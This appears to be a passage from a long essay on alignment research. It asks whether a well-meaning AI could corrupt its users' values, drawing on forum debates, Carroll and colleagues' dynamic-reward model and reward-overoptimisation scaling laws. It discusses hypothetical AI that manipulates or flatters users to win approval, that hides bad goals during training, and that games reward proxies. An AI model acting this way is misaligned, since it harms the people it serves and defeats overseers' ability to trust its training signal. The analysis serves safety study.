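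*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that this reply works only if the AI's final goals are overwhelming and stay stable as it learns. Bostrom claims only that an AI *could* be programmed that way, which is enough for a thesis about possible minds but less useful for predicting what a trained AI will be like. One critic similarly argued that we can't assume a treatment that made drug addicts much more intelligent would leave their craving unchanged. *The Domain of Orthogonality* goes further and argues that if moral truths do motivate those who know them, a large part of Bostrom's range of combinations of intelligence and goals is impossible.

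The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that an AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He thinks this is possible but not obvious. The realist on the EA Forum gives the orthogonality thesis close to a 50 per cent chance of being true. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that every clever mind could have a goal like counting sand, but they depend on disputed claims about ethics and motivation, so a developer would be unwise to rely on them.

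They may also fail to reassure someone who wants to be protected from having her values changed against her will. An AI that follows the moral truth will serve the teacher's values only where they agree with that truth. If people have much heavier duties to strangers than she thinks, the AI might deliberately try to change her values. The EA Forum realist accepts an extreme version of this, writing that if it were objectively good for an AI to kill us, then we should be killed.

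### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks language models have given evidence on the question. He recalls many people saying in about 2015 that it would be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. He regards models trained to follow instructions as weak general AIs that do follow human values, and says people should now be more optimistic.

The usual answer is that Barnett has misunderstood the old argument. On this view, nobody doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and the hard part was always getting it to care about them. Part of the disagreement is about *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story by Yudkowsky about a machine that grants wishes by making chosen outcomes happen. The machine has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids futures in which anyone presses the button. As one user reaches for the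 button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. Yudkowsky has since added a note explaining that the story is about what an AI is made to value, and denying that it means machines would find human wishes hard to grasp, as some readers had thought.

In his 2013 reply to Loosemore, Bensinger already granted that a superintelligence would understand its makers, which supports Yudkowsky's side of this history. But his argument also assumed that the makers would have to set the AI's goals before it could understand what they meant, and he thought that teaching an early AI the meaning of human instructions might be extraordinarily difficult. This part of the history supports Barnett, because language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, before developers train them to behave in particular ways and long before any of them is superintelligent.

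In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith thinks that an AI is more likely to be motivated by honesty if it understands the concept early, though he accepts that it could understand honesty without being motivated by it. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not make people want to spread their genes as such because for most of history nobody had the concept of genes. If an AI already has the concepts of honesty and harm, its developers can use them as targets in shaping its motives. He still finds it quite plausible that the motives of present AIs would turn out to be strange if we understood them properly.

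Barnett also claims that models carry out the instructions people intend, as well as understanding them. His critics sometimes answer only the claim about understanding. If he is right, "it knows but doesn't care" is a poor description of how models usually behave, although a later section covers models that can explain a fault and still commit it.

The best reply to this claim is that good behaviour in training doesn't show that an AI has good values. One defender of the older view argued in a forum exchange that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will get its experiments wrong, but an AI that secretly wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that being helpful is the best way to get the chance, will do as well in training as one that really wants to help.

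Another participant answered that developers can make training penalize whatever they choose. If half of a model's training examples test whether it behaves well, training will penalize bad preferences as much as false beliefs. The corrections can also become more precise over time. If a model has learned never to lie, training can penalize it for telling the truth to Nazis who are looking for someone in hiding, which teaches it when lying is acceptable. The same person expected defenders of the older view to reply that a powerful AI will meet situations unlike any in its training, where people can no longer judge what it does.

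Trainers may be unable to detect value corruption even by a weak AI. They can easily mark down an assistant that insults the teacher or invents a statistic. To mark it down for corrupting her, they would have to notice that she was becoming worse, and they could not learn this from her satisfied ratings. Barnett's evidence is therefore strongest for good behaviour that people can recognise.

### An AI that is already aligned

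CyberByte asked about an AI that is aligned with its principal, not one that counts grains of sand or secretly calculates pi, so the orthogonality thesis can't answer the question alone. The thesis does show that premise 3 depends on the AI being aligned, because superintelligence isn't enough to support it.

An AI can be aligned with a person without sharing every concern she has, or would have if she thought about it. Consider two assistants that both sincerely try to do what the teacher wants. One thinks this means carrying out her requests, so it gives her the pastimes and arguments she asks for. It can predict that her earlier self would have been appalled by the result, but this affects its choices no more than the programmers' protest affects an AI whose goal is brain chemistry. The other assistant counts her earlier self's horror as part of what she wants, and brings it up before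 her values have changed. The two could be equally intelligent and make exactly the same predictions about her. They differ because their makers gave them different accounts of what it means to serve her, and someone who has never worried about her own values may not notice which assistant she has bought.

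## How much concern different alignment schemes give the AI

Dai first replied to CyberByte that, under some alignment schemes, an AI would be only as concerned about accidentally corrupting human values as the person it serves is.

CyberByte's reply depended on why the person is unconcerned. CyberByte was not very worried about someone who hasn't thought of the problem, because her superintelligent AI is presumably smart enough to think of it for her. If she doesn't care about the problem, her AI won't either. CyberByte regarded this as a classic case of an AI that is misaligned with Dai's values, since it serves her as it should and Dai dislikes the result. CyberByte added that unless Dai wants his own AI to rule everyone else's, some things will happen that he doesn't like.

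Dai replied that not caring about value corruption is probably an error. He saw no reason why both sides wouldn't benefit if he could help other people's AIs prevent or correct that error.

If someone doesn't mind his AI changing his values, whether correcting him is help or interference depends on what makes his indifference an error. Suppose the retired teacher has a neighbour who says his AI may change his values however it likes, as long as he enjoys the result. He then hears about a man whose AI left him contented and unable to care about his own children, and he changes his mind. The neighbour was wrong by his own standards, and an AI that pointed this out would have served him. But if he thought about the story for a year and still didn't mind, Dai could call him mistaken only by appealing to a moral truth or to other people's values, and the neighbour could fairly call Dai's help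 interference.

Paul Christiano thought this kind of indifference was the main obstacle. He wrote that most people don't care about preventing value drift and aren't inclined to think about how their preferences change, so they would often ignore a good method of preventing it. He described the problem as one in which society's values evolve and people have preferences about how. Dai objected that this description takes anti-realism for granted. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to change in ways they prefer. An AI that only has to follow its user's preferences about how his values change has nothing to do for the neighbour, who has no such preferences. But if there is a truth about what he should value, the AI may owe him help in finding it.

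The two also disagreed about how serious the problem was. Dai thought well-motivated AIs were about as likely to cause a catastrophe by corrupting human values as badly motivated AIs were to cause one in other ways. He put each risk above 20 per cent if superhuman AI comes fairly soon. Christiano guessed work on value drift would do about a tenth as much good as work on giving AIs the right motives. Both figures were personal judgements, and Dai said he wasn't sure how to argue for his.

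### Where the concern would come from

Dai claimed only that *some* schemes pass on the principal's indifference. Six common ones differ as follows.

| Scheme | What the AI aims at | Source of concern about corruption | If the principal has no concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Doing what the principal says | Her instructions | The AI does nothing about it |
| Seeking approval | Getting high ratings from her | Ratings that penalise bad influence | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
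| Corrigibility | Keeping her in control and able to correct it | Her corrections, and the fact that manipulation weakens her control | The AI may allow any change that leaves her formally in charge |
| Value learning | Acting on the values it infers | Signs that she cares how her values change | The AI learns that she doesn't mind |
| Idealised values | Serving what she would value after good reflection | The concern she would have then | The AI protects her anyway, if reflection would make her care |
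| Written statement of character | Behaving as its developers describe | The developers | The AI protects her as far as their rules go |

Instructions can protect a user's values, but she has to think of giving them, and she may later take them back. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, her precaution was useless, but if it always obeys the earliest, she can't change her mind even for a good reason. The assistant can't tell from her instructions alone which one to follow, so it needs some other rule.

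People can also give instructions that protect the wrong values. Dai pointed out that people who see no need for further moral development can tell their AIs to block any outside message that might change their values. The bigot could have had his AI block his colleague's arguments. The AI would have shared his concern about his values changing, and he would have remained a bigot as a result.

An AI that seeks approval may be unsafe even for a worried principal, because it can change her worry. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice's assistant learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction. It found that soothing her fears about her health worked better than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request and supports her bad diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied. Her earlier self might have been horrified, but only her later self rates the assistant's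 behaviour.

Developers of language models use a related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without special measures, this may teach a model to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Their warning concerns what the training rewards, but a model trained on approval may come to aim at something else, whether better or worse.

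A corrigible AI has some reason of its own to be careful, because a principal whom it has manipulated no longer really controls it. But if control means only having a working off switch, the retired teacher never lost control of her AI, since she could have switched it off on any day of those two years, even though she never wanted to.

Dai argued that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety, since it makes the AI depend on people who aren't safe themselves. Christiano answered that an AI can be corrigible to anyone, and that people in ordinary circumstances may not be the best choice. Developers might prefer an AI that is corrigible to idealised people, or to people in some safe environment. Dai asked whether Christiano's own plan, in which people work with AI assistants to train more capable ones, could produce an AI that is corrigible to idealised people. Christiano said it could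 but gave no details.

The neighbour's AI would then accept correction from a better-placed version of him, one with plenty of time, good information and nobody trying to influence him. That version might care about his values even though the real neighbour doesn't. But the AI might refuse if the real neighbour told it to carry on, and it would have to predict the judgments of someone who doesn't exist. The AI would have less to predict with a safe environment, because it could ask the real neighbour after he had spent a month without AI, though he would have to agree to go. Dai still saw some tension, since even idealised people may not be perfectly safe.

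One commenter expected a corrigible AI to move gradually towards value learning. As it learns what its goal should be, it acts more on that goal and less on its principal's orders. It can then infer concerns from what people do, even if nobody has given it those concerns as instructions. The neighbour says he doesn't mind how his values change, but last year he took a video game away from his son because it was making the boy cruel. A careful AI might conclude that he does care about such changes and has never thought of himself as being at risk.

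The AI might also draw foolish conclusions about what people want. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning preferences can infer that people prefer clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The AI can't solve this simply by asking people what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. Patients view a treatment more favourably when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. People's preferences also vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An AI that questions the neighbour about his values may therefore help create the answers it then treats as his.

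Idealised values address inherited indifference most directly, because the AI serves the concern a person would have after good reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" from 2004, is based on what people would want if, among other things, they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky meant humanity as a whole, but the idea can also be applied to a single person. If such reflection would make the neighbour care about his values, his AI should protect them now, which is the outcome Dai hoped for. If it wouldn't, the AI inherits the indifference of his idealised self. How often that would happen depends on how wide the basin of attraction is. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could obtain an idealised person's verdicts, and mention a philosopher whose ideal observer has to be omniscient.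 An AI would have to estimate those verdicts, and the neighbour would have little means of checking the estimate.

Developers can write a statement of character, which describes how they want an AI to behave, and then train the AI to fit it. Anthropic calls its statement for Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both include a rule against manipulating users. Such a rule covers the neighbour whether or not he cares, so the AI's concern no longer depends on his.

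But the company that sets the rules can itself be indifferent. Carroll and colleagues expect developers to face strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being, and a company that earns more the longer people talk to its AI has a reason to keep such rules loose. Rules can also be too vague to decide difficult cases. For example, it is unclear whether the retired teacher's AI broke a rule against manipulation by answering her doubts so well. Developers could write a more specific rule, such as one requiring the AI to tell a user when her habits have changed a great deal since last year. The AI could follow that rule without any moral philosophy, but doing so would also trouble people who had changed for the better.

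### A model of values that an AI can change

Much of the difference between these schemes is in whose judgement counts when a person's judgement changes. Carroll and colleagues built their dynamic-reward model to make that choice explicit.

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in machine learning. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step and never changes. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over H steps.

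The dynamic-reward version adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A person's cognitive state θ includes everything in her that affects how she judges the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s while the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and leaves her in cognitive state θ′.

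Sometimes this makes no difference, because one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. When no policy is best by all of them, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose an objective that determines which cognitive states' scores count. Carroll and colleagues prove that after this choice one can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function, but the rewriting doesn't help anyone make the choice.

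Their simplest ambiguous case involves Bob and conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Showing him the content puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. Natural Bob gives the AI +10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing him the content. Influenced Bob gives it −100 for doing nothing and +100 for showing him the content. Each version of Bob would apply his scores to every step, including those when Bob is in the other state.

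Suppose the AI acts for ten steps and adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. If it always does nothing, it collects 10 × 10, or 100. If it always shows him conspiracies, natural Bob gives the first step −100 and influenced Bob gives each of the other nine +100, for a total of 800. An AI that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob would have given the ten steps of conspiracies a total of −1,000. Influenced Bob would give them +1,000, and would give ten steps of doing nothing −1,000.

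### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The name of the last, ParetoUD, is short for "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable".

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does with Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Shows him conspiracies | Rewards the AI for turning people into higher scorers |
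| Final reward | The person as he is at the end, for every step | Shows him conspiracies | Ignores everyone he was before the end |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start, for every step | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps Bob influenced if he starts that way | Locks in old values, or makes him miserable for the sake of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | The people he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving his natural development, and can still cause unwelcome changes |
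| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his values develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as he is now, for the next step only | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps influenced Bob influenced | Ignores later regret, and makes the AI less useful |
| Privileged reward | One version of him that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on which Bob they picked | Somebody may pick wrongly, and serving that version can change him into another |
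| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these correspond roughly to familiar systems. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks are close to real-time reward, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after it has affected them, and it also resembles myopic reward when they judge one answer at a time. A value learner that learns someone's values once and then stops uses something like initial reward, and idealised values are a kind of privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues say that all these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

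Final reward is even more dangerous for Bob than real-time reward, because the AI doesn't have to wait to benefit from influencing him. With only one step to act, it scores 10 if it does nothing, because natural Bob judges it, and 100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory, because influenced Bob judges it.

Real-time reward adds natural Bob's scores to influenced Bob's, which makes sense only if both use the same scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that they do. If natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the first step a harsher score, such as −10,000, and the AI would leave him alone. But Carroll and colleagues argue that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores until the total favored influencing him again, natural Bob could respond, and so on without end.

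In another of their examples, the person would rather the AI did nothing, both before and after it influences her. In her natural state, she gives 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influence. Once influenced, she gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. If the AI influences her nine times and does nothing on the last step, it earns 0, then eight scores of 20, then 25, for a total of 185. Real-time reward favours influencing her only because she scores everything higher once the AI has changed her.

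### Planning ahead

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans can stop it from influencing Bob, but only if the planning horizon is short enough. Over two steps, showing him conspiracies earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracies earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, predictable effects and no way to return to the original state. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, influence will earn more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

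A short horizon has its own dangers, however. An AI that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait because it pleases users at first, even if it later leaves them disillusioned with the service. Looking further ahead gives the AI a reason to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons, but no horizon removes every incentive to influence people. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. For example, a recommender might pick one video at a time but choose the one it expects to lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, its behaviour can approach that of a system that plans the whole session.

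### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD permits a policy only if every possible future version of the person, along with the present one, would find it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. Among those policies, it selects one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

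This gives the AI a concern for people's values that doesn't depend on how much they worry about them. A neighbour who doesn't care about the subject gets the same protection as Dai. But any one version of a person can refuse, as the bigot would have refused the arguments that ended his bigotry. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

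The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers an alternative to the eight objectives, in which a person whose values change weighs the values of her past, present and expected future selves together. But the weights are hard to choose. If both of Bob's selves count whether or not they ever exist, always showing him conspiracies beats always leaving him alone unless natural Bob gets about 65 per cent of the weight, and Bob's scores give no reason to choose 65 per cent over 50.

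Carroll and colleagues tried the eight objectives on five small invented examples and judged for themselves which results were acceptable. The examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would do so with real people. The model's reward functions also score the AI's actions and not the change from one reward function to another, so natural Bob can't directly say that he doesn't want anyone to change him in this way. This omission matters a great deal for Dai's worry, because a concern about value corruption is a preference about such changes. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include these preferences, though influenced Bob would presumably have some too.

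### The same numbers with a different story

Turning Bob into a pianist could seem welcome even with the same scores. Carroll and colleagues use his scores for a character called Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, Diana gives +10 to doing nothing and −100 to a nudge. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then gives +100 to nudges and −100 to doing nothing. She wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it to at the time.

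Diana's totals are the same as Bob's, but many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think it should get Diana off the couch. If they are right, an AI that knows only the scores and how they change will fail either Bob or Diana, whatever its objective.

One objection is that the AI should be given more information than the scores. Carroll and colleagues agree that anyone can write a suitable objective for a case as simple as Bob's or Diana's, but they doubt that anyone could do so for an assistant that influences people's hobbies, travel and politics all at once, because recording everything relevant to each case would be very hard.

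A language model is in a better position than this argument implies, because it reads the story as well as the scores and can easily tell exercise from conspiracy theories. But the moral judgement it relies on comes from its training, not from Bob or Diana, so the concern it shows depends on what its developers taught it. Diana may also have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, in which case the trainer is being paternalistic.

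### Making change itself the target

Two papers from 2026 take up the idea that alignment should deal with how values change. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a problem of control over time. They divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values), all of which can change through interaction with an AI. They argue that an aligned AI should regulate its own influence so that a person's values stay coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection. It should also limit manipulation and leave the person better able to act when the future is uncertain.

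This would make concern about corruption part of the AI's task, even if its principal never mentions it. It would also cover some of what happened to the retired teacher, whose short-term wants gradually took over from her commitments to her friends and to charity. But the conditions can conflict. The bigot's values were coherent before his colleague began to argue with him, and perhaps less coherent halfway through. Someone still has to decide which condition comes first and how much reflection is enough.

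The other paper describes a danger in serving people's recorded values too faithfully. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record M of its user's values V. At every step the record moves part of the way towards the user's current values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

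If λ is small, the record lags behind. The assistant also pulls the user's values V towards its record M by α(M − V), where α stands for both how closely the assistant keeps to the record and how strongly it influences the user. The user also learns from experience, which pulls her values by w(E − V) towards E, the values that work best in current conditions. Her friends influence her too, and she does some exploring of her own.

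Suppose, with invented numbers, that her values are at 0.5, her assistant's record is at 0 and the values that best suit her circumstances are at 1. If α is 0.4 and w is 0.2, her assistant lowers her values by 0.2 and experience raises them by 0.1. Leaving aside her friends and her exploring, she ends the step at 0.4, further from the best-suited values than when she began.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, whether or not those values suit the world. A user's values and her assistant's can therefore keep matching while both become less suited to the world. They conclude that strong alignment that doesn't adapt can lock people into outdated values, and that more adaptive alignment may reduce the risk.

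The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can't show that real ones do. It also treats fitting in with current conditions as a benefit. In a society that was becoming crueller, the best-suited values might be cruel ones, and an assistant that held someone back from adopting them would lower her score. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that fitting in is morally right, and they note that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. An assistant with a long memory might have kept the retired teacher in touch with her friends, but the same pull might have kept the bigot from changing, whether or not either of them cared about value corruption.

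## Whether an AI that cares can avoid corrupting people

Suppose the retired teacher bought the better assistant, which treats damage to her values as a harm to prevent. Premise 4 is that such an AI would succeed if it could also recognise corruption. Dai doubted this even in his own case, because his AI might have no safe way to ask him about choices it could not settle alone.

### The danger of asking

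A company offers to let the teacher relive her happiest memories so vividly that she couldn't tell them from real life. Her assistant can't work out whether she would want this on reflection. If it makes the offer sound attractive, she may think of little else. If it makes the offer sound unappealing, it is steering her, and if it doesn't mention the offer, it has made the decision for her.

Most questions are much safer than this one, but an AI that helps to run someone's life would have many to ask. Suppose it asks her 1,000 questions, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of lastingly corrupting her values. The chance of at least one lasting corruption is then 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. To keep that risk below 10 per cent, the AI could ask at most 105 of the questions and would have to guess the other 895 answers. If one guess in twenty were wrong, it would make about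 45 mistakes. It could guard against leading questions by asking each question twice, framed in opposite ways, but 2,000 equally risky questions would raise the chance of corruption to 86 per cent.

All these numbers are invented, and the example shows only that a tiny risk per question can add up to a large one. The assumption of independence also matters. If nearly all the danger lies in a few subjects, such as religion or grief, the AI can avoid those and ask about everything else. If one bad question makes her easier to mislead with the next, the danger grows as the AI asks more questions.

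CyberByte accepted that an overcautious AI might do badly, but blamed this on a lack of knowledge rather than a fault in anyone's values. On this view, the AI should use its principal's values to decide how much delay to accept for better information, and most people's values count being overtaken by competitors as bad. This is a good answer to the fear of paralysis, because an AI can always take the least bad option, but that option isn't necessarily safe. The AI also has to know how bad the principal thinks a small risk of corruption is compared with a month's delay, and if it doesn't know, it has to ask her about that too.

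### Waiting for a theory of corruption

Shah wanted the AI to hold back its risky questions until it and its overseers had a theory of value corruption. Shah also argued that the danger isn't unique to AI, since a question that would corrupt someone when an AI asks it would presumably corrupt her if she thought of it herself. People who want to become more careful already have to do so without a theory, and Shah thought an AI was unlikely to do something dangerous while helping them.

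The teacher can wait ten years to decide about reliving her memories, but a government deciding whether to allow the product may have only months. Dai answered that in a fast-moving world an AI might need guidance about many things before anyone had the theory, particularly if AI speeds up technology more than philosophy.

Competition makes waiting harder. If one company's assistant delays answering risky questions and a rival's doesn't, customers who want quick answers will go to the rival. Shah hoped that most power would lie with the overseers of AI systems rather than their users. Users could then still hurt themselves, but wider governance would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. Dai asked how large providers would keep their technology from leaking, or stop smaller firms from reinventing it and selling people whatever they asked for.

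Even without a rival, the user may want something risky. If the teacher hears about the memory product from a friend and tells her assistant to arrange it, the assistant must either obey or overrule her. Shah's arrangement wouldn't protect her from her own choice, though it might protect society from it.

### A stronger search for what people like

More intelligence helps an AI find harmless options, but it also helps the AI find whatever people rate most highly. An assistant that can consider a billion ways for the teacher to spend an evening will find some that are very unlike any evening she has known, and her ratings of those are the least reliable. A less capable assistant would have suggested something familiar, such as the cinema, which she could rate more reliably.

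In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured something similar in language models. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that learn from people's choices to score a language model's answers. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, they used a large reward model in place of a human and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers at first rose and then fell.

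Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the true score, which is the large model's score, scaled so that the average ordinary answer gets 0. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For this method, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the smaller model's errors offset that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at d = α/β.

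With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing among 147 answers gives the best result, and choosing among 24 million is no better than taking one at random. The last row goes far beyond the experiments. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from choices among at most 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on choices among up to 60,000.

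Random error alone wouldn't normally make the true score fall. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the ratings. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selection moving the answers outside the range the smaller model learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better, the model may learn to reward length and then give its top score to one that is far too long. Similarly, the teacher may have learned from ordinary life that absorbing pastimes are good for her, and may then give her highest rating to one that absorbs her completely.

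A superintelligence would probably also understand her better, which would move the peak. In the experiments, larger reward models and more data made the fall less severe. If β in the invented example were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and would come at 24 million answers. The outcome depends on whether the AI's understanding of the person improves fast enough as its search widens.

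### Where the comparison fails, and what came later

These experiments used language models of the GPT-3 generation, and they are more an analogy for value corruption than an instance of it. The judge was a fixed program, so searching could not change its standards, whereas the teacher's standards can change after she spends a month with the pastime her assistant found. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want. They advise caution in extending the results to stronger models. The models they tested were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately.

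One of their findings counts against a simple link between intelligence and harm. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not over-optimise more. Both reached their best true score at almost the same distance. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the damage came from the amount of selection rather than the ability of the model that wrote the answers. A more intelligent AI could choose to search less, but it would still have to know when to stop, and it couldn't rely on the ratings for that because they keep rising after the true score has begun to fall.

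Training a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true score. The results fit the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

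*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses how the amount of feedback limits the gain from searching harder. It finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed in selection. Once K passes log M, searching harder adds nothing and may do harm. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M. Because a logarithm grows very slowly, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants.

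An AI that learns what the teacher likes by asking her to compare things must therefore ask many more questions when it searches more widely, and each question carries its own risk. The theory may be too pessimistic about a superintelligence, because it treats the worth of each option as independent of the others. Someone who knows that the teacher hates cruelty can rule out millions of futures without asking about each. In the experiments, the true judge was again a large reward model, not a person. Aouad and colleagues also point to earlier work in which developers reduced over-optimisation by scoring doubtful answers pessimistically or by combining several reward models.

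In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further and argue that a sufficiently capable AI tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. To make such an objective safe, its designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Only a competent AI can do serious damage there, because the grid runs as before if the AI does nothing, and an AI that acts at random will struggle to get a single change accepted.

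Their remedy is to limit the AI's capabilities, and they claim that the right limit both prevents disaster and produces valuable results. This is nearly the opposite of CyberByte's suggestion, since it makes the AI safer by making it less capable. But their argument is about an objective that never changes, and an AI that cares about the teacher's values would presumably want to keep correcting its understanding of them.

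### Whether mistakes correct themselves

Christiano has argued that a corrigible AI would try to correct errors in its copy of its overseer's preferences. Most agents with a slightly wrong copy of someone's preferences would keep the errors and pass them on to any AI they built. A corrigible AI can tell, even with an imperfect copy, that its overseer would want it to have a better one, so it has a reason to improve the copy. Many flawed starting points therefore lead to the same result. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction around corrigibility, and it means developers only have to get close enough.

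Dai questioned this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The AI corrects its copy of the overseer's preferences to match her actual ones, but if people can be wrong about what they value, those preferences may themselves be a distorted version of her true values. Her meta-preferences are especially important. If she dislikes hearing arguments against her opinions, a more accurate copy of her preferences will make the AI better at keeping such arguments from her.

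Dai argued that anyone who concludes that a corrigible AI is safe must also assume a broad basin of attraction around human values themselves, so that people and their AIs reach the right values from a distorted start. But an AI that tries to learn someone's values and act on them would benefit from that basin too, which weakens Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility.

A commenter replied that corrigibility is mainly a way to prevent wrong preferences from becoming permanent, whereas a value-learning AI might act irreversibly on its best guess. Dai still saw a high risk that wrong preferences would become permanent, because an overseer with bad meta-preferences may never ask for the correction she needs. He thought some kinds of value learning might be safer in this respect, because developers could inspect the meta-preferences such an AI had learned, see that they were dangerous,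 and intervene.

The commenter who thought the basin broad in some respects and narrow in others also suggested that a careful AI might stay inside it by checking its reasoning about values for mistakes, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. This works if the process removes mistakes faster than it adds them, and a small difference between those rates can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the teacher and her AI remove 20 per cent of her current moral mistakes and add new ones equal to 10 per cent. After twenty years, she has about 12 per cent of the original number. If they add 30 per cent instead, she has almost seven times the original number.

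The kind of mistake people make first probably matters as much as its size, because some mistakes can keep them from finding others. Someone who overrates a charity can find out that it achieves little, but may never check if they also think that doubt is disloyal. By an estimate Dai called generous, the equivalent of three people were working full-time on metaphilosophy or meta-preferences in connection with AI. He asked how likely people were to be careful enough given that number.

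*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* is more hopeful. It argues that a capable AI that starts close enough to full alignment (inside the "basin") would work out for itself that it should keep learning human values. This has three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its goals, even though its present goals will always give it a reason not to. It must already care about what people want, so that the changes aim at that. And it must stay inside the basin until the process is complete.

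Value corruption threatens the last of these. The end point is defined by what people would agree with if they were well informed and thinking clearly, but the AI has to reach it with the help of actual people, whom it may be changing.

### When people approve every step

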